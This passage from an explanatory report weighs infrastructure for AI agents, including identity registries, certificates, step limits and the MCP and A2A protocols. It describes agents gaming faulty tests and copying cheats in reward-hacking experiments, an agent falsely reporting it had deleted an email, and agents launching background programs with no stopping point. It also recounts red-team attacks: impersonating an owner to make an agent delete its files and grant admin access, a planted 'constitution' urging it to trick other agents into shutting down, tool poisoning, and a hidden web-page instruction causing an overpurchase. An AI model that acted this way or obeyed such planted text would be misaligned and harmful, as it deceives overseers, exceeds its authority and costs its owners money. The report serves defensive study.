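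In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how common such policies were. Cranor had led the group that wrote the P3P specification. Their study, *Token Attempt*, examined compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Of the 100 most visited websites, 21 had faulty policies. For 98% of the invalid policies, Internet Explorer's default settings let the cookies through.

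Some of the errors were typing mistakes. But thousands of sites had identical invalid policies, which web developers had been recommending to one another as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Even a Microsoft support page recommended one. The one-third figure therefore doesn't measure deliberate deception, since many site owners probably copied the codes without knowing what they meant. It also leaves out sites that sent a valid policy but didn't follow it.

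The study concluded that users could not rely on compact policies unless regulators acted against false ones. By then most other browsers had dropped P3P or never supported it, and Microsoft later removed it from Windows 10.

### Why one succeeded and two failed

Public testing helped post-quantum cryptography because it exposed SIKE's weakness before anyone depended on it. But openness alone does not explain the different outcomes, since the designers of SET and P3P also published drafts and invited comments. Reviewers could check SET's signatures on paper, but not whether shoppers would install a wallet. Google and Cloudflare tested post-quantum methods with real browsers years before they needed them, and found the problem with long messages, which no mathematical review would have found.

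Those trials were possible because browsers and servers already began each connection by choosing a method that both supported. Engineers could add SIKE, drop it and later switch to ML-KEM without changing the rest of HTTPS. SET, by contrast, required buyers, shops and banks to adopt a whole new payment system together. But too much choice also causes delays. Vendors of IPsec, a protocol that protects traffic between company networks, shipped post-quantum methods that did not work together, and Cloudflare estimates that this delayed the switch by years. The web settled on one hybrid method, and deployment followed quickly.

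SET also required far more work from users than any of the others. P3P required almost none, because Internet Explorer handled it automatically, but it still failed. Making a protection easy to use makes it more likely to spread, but it may still not protect anyone.

Organizations with the power to require post-quantum encryption helped it spread. Browser makers turned it on for their users, and governments set deadlines for their own systems and suppliers. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027. The card companies had similar power over shops but held back from using it.

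Microsoft used its power to promote P3P, but it could enforce only the presence of a privacy policy, so a false policy worked just as well as a true one. In contrast, a server that falsely claims to support ML-KEM cannot complete a connection that uses it, so the other side finds out immediately. Requiring a protection is therefore much more useful when someone can check that it is real.

Three cases cannot show how much any of these four features matters, because many explanations fit the outcomes equally well. SET may have failed mainly because HTTPS was already good enough for most shoppers, and P3P because advertisers had too much to lose from honest policies. These are also well-known cases, not a random sample of early protections, and many others probably failed unnoticed.

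The success is also incomplete. Nobody has shown that post-quantum encryption has stopped a real attack, and most websites still prove their identity with the old signatures. Anyone who learns to forge those signatures before websites replace them could impersonate a website, even to a visitor whose browser has post-quantum encryption.

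## What safety infrastructure might AI agents need?

A developer can test an agent thoroughly and still not know what it will do among strangers and other agents. Researchers put agents in that situation in two 2026 studies. Many of the agents' failures depended partly on things outside the agents, such as a chat service that let anybody use the owner's name, so better training would have only partly fixed the problem.

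### How agents behave together

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a computer and to messaging services. The agents had email accounts and long-term memory, and could run almost any command on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it on the chat service Discord.

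Several attacks worked because an agent could not tell who was giving it orders. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher, it noticed that their permanent user ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the false name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

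Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it, and it soon included "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in unusual ways. On one, Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

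The agents did resist some attacks. One refused more than 14 versions of a request that used fake system commands to claim special authority. Two others rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the owner on Discord, through an account the impostor would have controlled if the email had been true.

Shapira and colleagues show that these failures can happen, but they did not try to estimate how often, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent. Better training might have led Ash to check the permanent ID in every channel. But that would help only on services that have such an ID, and agents increasingly work across many services.

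*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 more controlled experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to get past a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

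Vaid changed this behavior a good deal without changing the agents. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. After a warning from an honest teammate, only 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record labeled it as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

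Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In the next round 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Where honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated in that last round. Cheating did not carry over to the next problem in these networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

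These rates are a poor guide to how often cheating would start in ordinary work, because no honest agent could complete the tasks and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, so training may be able to solve this particular problem. But a company with a well-behaved agent cannot choose which models its suppliers and customers use. Testing agents one at a time would also have missed most of the cheating.

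Chan and colleagues propose nine kinds of infrastructure for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions and responding to harm. Zittrain adds a limit on how long an agent can run unattended and a way to label agents without naming their owners.

### Finding the person behind an agent

Identity binding links an agent, or something it has done, to a legally responsible person or company. That person or company proves its identity, and the system ties it to the agent. Banks already check their customers' identities, and many websites let people log in with a Google account. These systems help much less when two agents deal directly with each other. The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026) reports that there is still no reliable way to tell who is behind an agent on the open web. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols,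 has joined a project to develop one.

The main objection to identity binding is the loss of anonymity. If every agent carried its owner's name, whistleblowers would be easier to find, stalkers would have more information about their targets, and people might be less willing to explore unpopular ideas. Zittrain suggests a label that works like a license plate. A driver can report the plate of a car that cut them off without learning who owns it, because only the authorities can look that up. Data an agent sends would carry a label that marks it as coming from an agent and provides a way to reach the person responsible.

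Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed proposal, which came out of a workshop in August 2026. An agent's owner would register it with an independent registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. The identifier would be "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each website sees a different one, so two sites cannot easily combine their records on a user. A seller could ignore the identifier, check only that it was valid, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's permissions. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive information, including the owner's name, and release it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

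This would protect an agent's owner from strangers, but not from a government that can force the registry to hand over names, or from anyone who breaks into it. A whistleblower in a country with weak courts would be taking a serious risk. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding will not suit every use of agents, and Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more identification when the stakes are higher. People already have to identify themselves to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The privacy objection is a strong argument against requiring identification everywhere, but a much weaker one against requiring it when an agent opens a bank account for its owner.

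People who do not use agents may also lose some privacy. A website that turns away unregistered agents has to tell them apart from humans, and the usual tests, such as picking out traffic lights in photographs, are unreliable. The site might therefore ask everybody to prove they are human. Otherwise, an agent like MJ Rathbun, which attacked Scott Shambaugh, could avoid the system by posing as a person.

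An agent ID identifies one running agent, much as a tail number identifies one aircraft. If a firm ran a thousand copies of the same agent and an attacker hijacked one, a website could use the IDs to block that copy and keep serving the rest. An ID could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates to do parts of a job. Websites can already issue access keys that do some of this, but each key works only on the service that issued it. An agent ID is of little use until many services recognize it.

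Agents are also easier to copy than aircraft. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to track agents that split, merge or produce clones, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Nobody has much experience running an identity system for such agents.

A thief who stole an agent's ID could act in the owner's name and leave the owner with the blame. Cryptography can prevent the simplest impersonation, copying a display name, by requiring an agent to prove that it holds a secret key. But thieves can steal keys too, and the intruder who altered Orange España's routing records needed only a password. A registry can limit the damage by canceling stolen IDs quickly, and owners can help by giving each agent narrow permissions.

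A hijacked agent is harder to deal with than a stolen ID, because its ID is genuine. The ID shows who is responsible for the agent, but not whether that person still controls it. Attackers could also use IDs to find agents worth hijacking.

### Certifying what an agent does

A certificate is a signed claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how often a person reviews its actions, or whether it deletes confidential information after a job. Agent certificates would cover much more than the HTTPS certificates that websites use, and some of the claims would be very hard to check. For example, a certifier can confirm that an agent has a spending limit, but nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never break a rule.

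TRUSTe, which sold websites a seal for good privacy practices, shows how badly certification can go. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each form on a site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and checked downloads for spyware. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, also by Edelman, reports that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others in a sample of more than 500,000.

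A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. Edelman argues that TRUSTe's checks were so lax that dubious sites could easily get the seal, and that these sites were especially keen to have it. TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because its income came from the sites it certified. It reportedly withdrew only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

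TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. Edelman's comparison has weaknesses. SiteAdvisor looked for problems such as spam and spyware rather than breaches of TRUSTe's rules, and nearly 95% of the certified sites passed. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But later evidence supports the charge of lax checking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), a US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

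Certificates can be useful. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some value as a sign of trustworthiness, though Edelman considered it limited. Certifiers of agents would probably still need outside supervision, and their certificates should cover only claims that someone can check. Checking was also a problem for P3P, because browsers could not tell whether a website's privacy policy was true.

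Sometimes a buyer can check an agent's work directly and ignore its certificates. Chan and colleagues give the example of a customer who tests code an agent wrote. This is a good idea when the tests are good, but Vaid's agents often passed tests by cheating.

### Shaping what agents do

An agent channel is a separate entrance to an online service, like the guest network on a home Wi-Fi router. If a malicious message spread from agent to agent, the service could close this entrance and keep serving people. It could also require agents to show an ID there, and give them a plain interface with fewer places for an attacker to hide instructions. The main weakness is that agents can ignore the channel and use the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with faster service and higher usage limits. They think services may have to do this soon, because agents will have less need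 for a separate entrance as they get better at using websites built for people.

An oversight layer monitors an agent and lets somebody step in, for instance to reject a payment or supply missing information. Card companies do something similar when they query an unusual purchase. The main weakness is that people who get too many requests stop reading them. Zittrain gives the example of somebody who grants an app every permission it requests because they want to see a hamster dance. An AI system can do some of the reviewing, but it costs money and can also make mistakes. Companies may also be reluctant to offer controls that reduce their income, such as a setting that stops an agent from looking at advertisements.

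Agents can already communicate through protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent, which builds on HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. These protocols could let agents warn each other about a security flaw or agree on how to handle confidential information. But they would also give spammers and scammers a way to reach agents, and a hijacked agent could use them to hijack others. In Vaid's experiments, teammates learned how to cheat from the same record they used to learn from each other's code.

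Commitment devices make promises binding. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. On Kickstarter, people pay for a project only if enough others pledge money too. Agents could use similar arrangements to fund shared projects, or to agree to avoid a risky activity as long as others also avoid it. Software can easily enforce a promise to transfer money, but it needs a reliable source of information to tell whether a builder has finished a house. Binding promises can also do harm, since an agent that has misunderstood its user may commit the user's money to the wrong thing.

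Zittrain proposes a step limit for agents that nobody is watching any more. It would stop an agent after a certain number of steps, much as the internet's "time to live" limit discards packets after a certain number of hops, and the agent would stay stopped until a person restarted it. Some kinds of agent could have more steps than others, and a label showing that an agent had a million steps left might make people wonder what it was up to.

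In one incident in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for about an hour. A limit on the number of steps an agent can take could have stopped them sooner. In another incident, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking a file. Ash wrote two background programs with no stopping point and said the setup was complete. A limit on Ash's own steps would not have stopped these programs, so the limit would have to cover everything an agent starts, including other agents.

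A step limit would be harder to enforce than time to live. A packet has to pass through other people's routers, which do the counting, but an agent may run on its owner's computer, where the owner could turn the counter off. Websites could refuse agents without a trustworthy counter, but they would need a way to verify the counter. A step limit would not prevent harm that takes only one step, such as sending a stranger somebody's address.

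### Reporting and undoing harm

Incident reporting systems collect information about harm and near misses so that others can avoid them. Aviation has confidential ones, which make people more willing to admit mistakes. Chan and colleagues want agents to be able to file reports too. This would be especially useful when an agent runs on its owner's computer, where no AI company can monitor it but the agents it deals with could report it. The main weakness is that an attacker could submit thousands of convincing false reports and bury the real ones. The system could require people to identify themselves before filing, but some would then stay silent.

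An agent's own account of an incident may also be wrong. Ash once claimed to have deleted an email containing a secret, but it had only wiped the email program on its own machine, and its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. Investigators would therefore need records from outside the agent. Hadfield and colleagues also propose that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards" reporting how their models behave after release, including any attempts to escape human control.

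A rollback undoes an agent's action. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down harmful posts. Sellers may resist rallbacks because they can't plan easily if customers can undo their orders at any time. Rollbacks can also make people careless, because if somebody else pays for an agent's mistakes, its developer has less reason to prevent them and its user has less reason to watch it. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, so that users pay a premium or a share of each loss.

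Some actions cannot be undone. A backup could have restored the files that Ash deleted, but nothing could make a buyer forget Matt Robb's address or reverse an injury caused by a robot. The person harmed can sometimes get compensation. Otherwise, the protection has to come before the agent acts, so there is good reason to let agents make reversible decisions freely and require human approval for irreversible ones.

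### An order that goes wrong

Suppose a dental clinic asks its agent to buy 30 boxes of printer paper, which should cost about $900. The agent reads a web page that compares suppliers. The page's author earns a commission on receipt paper and has hidden an instruction in the page for AI agents to order 300 boxes of it. The agent follows the instruction and sends a $6,000 order to a supplier's agent. The supplier doesn't know about the hidden instruction.

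The clinic's oversight layer has the best chance of stopping the order. It could detect that the amount is far higher than usual and request the office manager's approval. If the clinic has no oversight layer, or the manager clicks "approve" without reading the request, the order goes through to the supplier.

The supplier's agent checks the buyer's agent ID, which is valid because the clinic's agent really did send the order. The ID alone does not stop the mistake, but it lets the supplier block this agent later without blocking the clinic's other agents. Identity binding assures the supplier that a real business is responsible for the bill. Without it, the supplier might have nobody to pursue for payment, or might refuse to sell to agents at all.

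If a certificate showed that the agent may spend only $1,000 without approval, the supplier's agent could turn down the order or ask for the manager's consent. Without a certificate, or with one as unreliable as TRUSTe's seal, the supplier could not tell that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Two other pieces of infrastructure affect the sale itself. A communication protocol with separate fields for product and quantity makes clear what the clinic's agent ordered, even though it ordered the wrong thing. Without one, the two firms might later disagree about that too. Escrow keeps the $6,000 with a third party until the clinic accepts the delivery. Without it, the supplier already has the money when the clinic discovers the mistake.

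The clinic's manager discovers the excess order of receipt paper the next morning. Without any arrangement for a rollback, the clinic may be left with far more paper than it can use. If the boxes are still in the warehouse, a rollback can cancel the order and refund the money. If they are on a truck, somebody has to pay to bring them back, and the supplier can reasonably say that it did nothing wrong, so the two firms would do better to agree in advance who pays.

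The web page is still online, so other firms' agents may make the same mistake. An incident report would let those firms block the page. If the supplier receives many such orders, it can close its agent channel for a few hours and keep selling to people. Without a separate channel, it would have to close the whole shop or keep accepting bad orders. A step limit would probably not have prevented the clinic's order, which took only a few steps. A step limit would help if a hidden message told the agent to order more paper every hour.

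None of this would identify the author of the page. The registry holds the names of people who use agents, and the author did not need an agent to hide a message on a website. The clinic might find out who received the commission through ordinary detective work.

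## Are the designs that AI agents run on already becoming fixed?

Some designs are starting to become fixed. Two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), have become common ways to connect agents to services and to one another, and large companies have built products on them. But their designers still made major changes to both in 2026, and there is no standard way yet for an agent to prove whom it works for.

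### How many people use agents

In October 2026, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for customers on its more expensive plans. On December 2 it opened them to people paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using any accounts the user connects.

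Figures from businesses are more informative than the number of accounts, which is a poor guide to how often people let an agent act for them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that millions of people use services connected to the company's AI model Claude every day, and that the company's directory lists more than 950 of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog quotes a director at Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, as saying that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries there each month.

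### What MCP and A2A do

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a separate connection for each pair of AI application and service, so linking 20 applications to 500 services would take 10,000 connections. With MCP, each application and each service has to support the protocol only once, which would take 520 implementations.

A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of "tools" for tasks such as searching a calendar or adding an event. Each tool has a name, a description and the details of what information it needs. The AI application fetches the list of tools and gives it to the language model, which chooses a tool and fills in the required information. The application then sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. This design allows an attack called tool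 poisoning, in which a malicious operator hides instructions in a tool's description and the model follows them.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 to connect agents with one another. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and hand over a task, even if different companies built the two agents. A dental clinic's agent could use MCP to check how much printer paper the clinic has left, and A2A to order more from a supplier's agent.

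Neither company controls its protocol alone any more. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. A2A moved there in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in 2025.

The number of organizations supporting A2A grew from about 50 to more than 150 in its first year, and Microsoft and Amazon built it into their cloud services, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An organization can support a standard without using it much, so particular deployments are better evidence of whether the design is becoming fixed. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its devices, to the agents inside other companies' apps. If Huawei changed protocols, the makers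 of those apps would have to change too.

MCP's use is harder to measure. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, and Anthropic says that number quadrupled during 2026. But automated systems often download a new copy each time they build a program, so MCP has far fewer users than downloads.

### Major changes in 2026

In older versions of MCP, an application first opened a session, and the server gave it a session number to attach to every later request. A busy service runs many copies of its server, so either all requests in a session had to reach the same copy, or the copies had to share a record of every session. The July 2026 version removed sessions. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

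This broke existing software. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on advertising companies. A2A's first stable version, released in March, also broke existing software by changing how messages label their contents. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) points out that developers had to alter every program that reads those messages.

These changes are good evidence that neither protocol was locked in by mid-2026. MCP's maintainers knew of a better design and moved to it, despite a very large installed base. Their software kits made this easier. Many developers use a kit instead of implementing the protocol themselves, and the four main kits supported the new version on the day it came out. When railways changed their couplers, by contrast, workers had to refit each car. Still, some developers will take much longer than others to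 adopt the new version.

In May, the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that removing sessions "needed a clean break", but that they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm. From now on, they will wait at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. They also want developers to try new features as optional extensions before those features become part of the core.

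Businesses need this kind of stability, but it creates some inertia. An unsafe feature would normally stay in the protocol for at least a year after the maintainers decided to drop it. That is short compared with the decade or more it took to secure internet routing or web traffic. The bigger delay may come afterwards, because servers that people have stopped updating will still have the feature.

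The redesign also helped with oversight. A server can now pause mid-task to ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files, without keeping a connection open. The database company Supabase can now ask users for confirmation before running a command that would delete data, which it had wanted to do but found difficult under the old design.

### How MCP handles permission

The first version of MCP did not require servers on the internet to check who was connecting. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one computer, where users already trust what they have installed.

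Four months later, in March 2025, the designers adopted OAuth, the system behind the screens where you choose whether an app may read your calendar. If you agree, the app gets a token, a digital key that gives it limited access without revealing your password. Since June 2025, servers have also had to check that a token is for them and not for another service.

An app has to register with a service before it can ask for a token. At first MCP's designers recommended "dynamic registration", in which the app registers automatically. This is convenient because the service's operator cannot know in advance about every app that might connect, but an attacker can register just as easily. In November 2025 the designers began to prefer a method in which the app points to a web address where its developer publishes its details. In July 2026 they declared dynamic registration obsolete, though it still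 works for now.

Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for MCP servers and found 7,973 that responded correctly. About 41% of them let anybody use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one intended only for internal use gave access to more than 5,000 business records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

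Requiring a login did not make a server secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. Dynamic registration was faulty on 97% of them. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account. The researchers could test only servers that let them register automatically and complete a login, so the roughly 2,300 other OAuth servers they found may be more or less secure.

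Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, started from two public directories and found fewer open servers. Of the 179 servers Sohail tried in June 2025, 76 were reachable, and only seven of those showed their tools to anyone who asked. Smithery, a commercial host that puts its own login system in front of its customers' servers, hosted 56 of the reachable servers. Of these, 53 required a login and three failed to connect properly. All seven open servers were among the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten of which required a login. The open share outside Smithery was therefore 35%, close to Zhou's figure, although 20 servers is a very small sample.

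Smithery's customers may already have been more careful than other operators, but it probably matters more that they did not have to set up a login themselves. A large host can fix a weakness for many servers at once, just as large carriers protect small networks by rejecting false internet routes. But one failure can also affect many servers, and 65 of the 76 in Sohail's sample were on Cloudflare's network. Logins also keep out researchers who want to check tools for hidden instructions, so Sohail could scan only the seven open servers, all of which passed.

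It is unclear how much of this insecurity comes from inertia. Some operators probably set up their servers before the rules changed and never updated them, but others may have launched insecure servers afterwards. A demonstration server with no private data may not need a login.

### How websites recognize an agent

Websites have long tried to recognize automated visitors, with limited success. A visiting program usually sends its name, but it can send a false one. Some companies publish the internet addresses that their agents use, but these are confusing when an agent runs on rented computers, because the addresses belong to the cloud company.

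*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests to websites. The company behind an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes that address. The website fetches the public key from the address to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the website can recognize the same sender next time.

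Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their proposal is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group planned to finish its main standards by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog. In September it was still revising this draft, though Cloudflare already checks such signatures. Agents already use the unfinished standard, and some still send the web address in a simpler format from earlier drafts, so Meunier and Major allow websites to accept both formats.

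A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at a certain web address. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. Someone with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. In the printer-paper example, the supplier could use a signature to recognize a familiar sender, but not to confirm that the clinic wanted the paper.

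Recognizing the same agent on every visit also reduces privacy. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) suggests a system that would let websites block unwanted agents, or limit how many requests they make, without linking a request to a particular sender. Websites that want to build a record of each agent's behavior will probably prefer signatures.

### Showing who authorized an agent

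Engineers are further from agreeing on how an agent should prove that its user authorized an action. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who include engineers from Amazon, OpenAI and the identity company Okta, warn that people are inventing incompatible systems when existing standards would often work. In their design, each agent has a unique identifier and credentials that expire quickly. The user delegates authority to the agent, and records show on whose behalf it acted. The language model never sees the credentials, so a hidden instruction cannot trick it into revealing them.

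They also advise against identifying agents with static API keys, which work like long-lived passwords for programs. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of MCP servers already relied on such keys or similar fixed tokens.

The proposals look fragmented. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) and *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) are separate designs with the same name. Singla's avoids central identity providers. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) would combine existing methods without inventing new kinds of token. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) concentrates on records, because existing logs often do not show who delegated a task or what the user wanted. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so many drafts do not mean that a standard is close.

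According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, a July 2026 session in Vienna considered starting a group to work on agent protocols more broadly, but its charter was still under discussion. The chairs said such a group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but could not direct them. The organizers wanted to identify what was needed partly by examining protocols already in wide use (IETF, 2026, session slides). Early choices by Anthropic and Google could therefore influence official standards even if the IETF never adopts MCP or A2A, which would be a form of path dependence, though not necessarily a harmful one.

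Slow progress may have some benefit. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that computer scientists have good methods for controlling programs whose behavior is specified in advance, but much less developed ones for programs that decide what to do as they go. If so, engineers who settled every detail of delegation now might have to undo some of that work later.

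### What is likely to harden

AI models are the easiest part of an agent to replace. Companies release new ones every few months, and some operators, including MJ Rathbun's, switch between them freely. An agent's accounts, and any permissions attached to them, can outlast any one model.

Permissions build up because granting them is easier than reviewing them. Someone who connects an agent to their email may forget about it, but the agent keeps its access until the token expires or someone cancels it. Companies can now grant access on a much larger scale. Anthropic, for example, lets an administrator approve a connection once, and employees then get it automatically when they first log in. This could make permissions easier to withdraw, since the administrator can manage them in one place. But once a thousand people rely on a connection, the administrator may hesitate to cut it off.

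Connections between businesses are harder to change because several companies have to act. Chan and colleagues worry that agents could end up with an insecure protocol for the same reason internet routing did. A leading company might also design an ID system that does not recognize competitors' IDs, to make its own agents more attractive. Chan and colleagues compare this to restaurant reviews, since a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google.

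Users' habits may also make designs harder to change, though there is little evidence yet. People used to an agent that shops without asking may see a new confirmation step as a fault. Muse and Dots are only a few months old, so their makers can probably still change what users expect.

### Why agent channels may be urgent

Most of these designs become harder to change as more people use them. Agent channels, the separate entrances for agents, could instead become harder to introduce as agents improve. When Chan and colleagues proposed them in 2025, agents had trouble with websites made for people, so the agents' operators might have accepted an ID requirement in return for an easier entrance. Operators have less reason to accept that requirement as their agents get better at using those websites.

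Suppose an agent completes 60% of the bookings it attempts on a travel company's ordinary website and 95% of those it attempts through a special channel that requires ID. Its operator would probably accept the ID requirement to gain 35 percentage points. If the agent improves to 94% on the ordinary website, the channel adds only one point, and many operators would not bother with it.

MCP provides some evidence on this, because an MCP server is in effect a separate entrance for agents. Use of MCP grew quickly in 2026 even as agents got better at browsing, so demand for separate entrances has not faded yet. They may still be faster and cheaper for agents to use than web pages. But Dots can also browse the web, so the operator of a website that offers both entrances cannot assume that every agent will choose the one with stricter rules.

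A website could instead discourage agents from using its ordinary interface. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for visitors that click faster than people do and limiting what they can access. This would work without the agent's cooperation, but the agent's operator could avoid detection by slowing it down.

### Does AI make old technology cheap to replace?

Inertia would matter less if AI could rewrite old software cheaply, and there is good evidence that it often can. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did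 most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line.

In both cases, one organization controlled the code and could decide when to switch. With a shared protocol, a firm's gain from switching depends on how many of its partners have switched. In the earlier example of firms moving to a safer protocol, a switching cost of 0.1 meant that a firm gained from moving only after half of its partners had moved. If AI made switching free, this threshold would fall only to about 45%. Better programming would not prevent the main loss from moving early, which was losing contact with partners who had not yet moved.

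AI helps much more when firms can run both protocols at once. If the burden of doing so is 0.02, a firm gains from adding the safer protocol once 10% of its partners have it. If AI cuts the burden to 0.002, the threshold falls to 1%, low enough that almost any firm could go first.

Cheaper programming can also help when much of the benefit goes to strangers. In the earlier example, each user got only 0.05 of the value of the safer protocol and would not pay 0.1 to switch. If AI reduced the cost to 0.02, each user would have a net gain of 0.03 once everyone had switched. But some protections continue to cost money after installation. A marketplace that earns fees from untraceable agents would lose those fees if it required IDs, even if the software were cheap to write.

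Agents may also be able to work around differences between protocols. Chan and colleagues describe a proposal in which two agents agree in ordinary language on a format for their data. This could work well for the details of an order but is less useful for identity, because an agent cannot make a bank trust an ID from a registry that the bank does not recognize.

When AI speeds up only part of a job, work can pile up in the other parts, as it has with security flaws. Anthropic keeps a public list of software flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the list and counted 217 flaws with a recorded fix and 4,866 more that people had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix.

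The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the list. AI can both find flaws and write repairs, but a maintainer still has to decide whether a repair is safe and release it, and then users have to install it. Faster programming also would not have removed the legal and business worries that made network operators slow to reject false routes.

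Easier programming could even add to inertia. If a small business can link its systems to agents in an afternoon, there will be many more links to find and update later, including some that everybody has forgotten. More than half of the servers Sohail tried were unreachable, which suggests operators had already abandoned many of them. A server that has shut down does no harm, but an abandoned one that is still running could keep accepting insecure logins for years.

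## How can anyone tell what to build before the need is clear?

Nobody can predict every harm that AI agents will cause, but people can still choose protections sensibly by starting with harms whose causes are familiar and favoring protections that are easy to correct. Some cases remain difficult, such as agent IDs, because waiting makes them harder to add even though it is difficult to design them well early.

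### Choosing what is easy to correct

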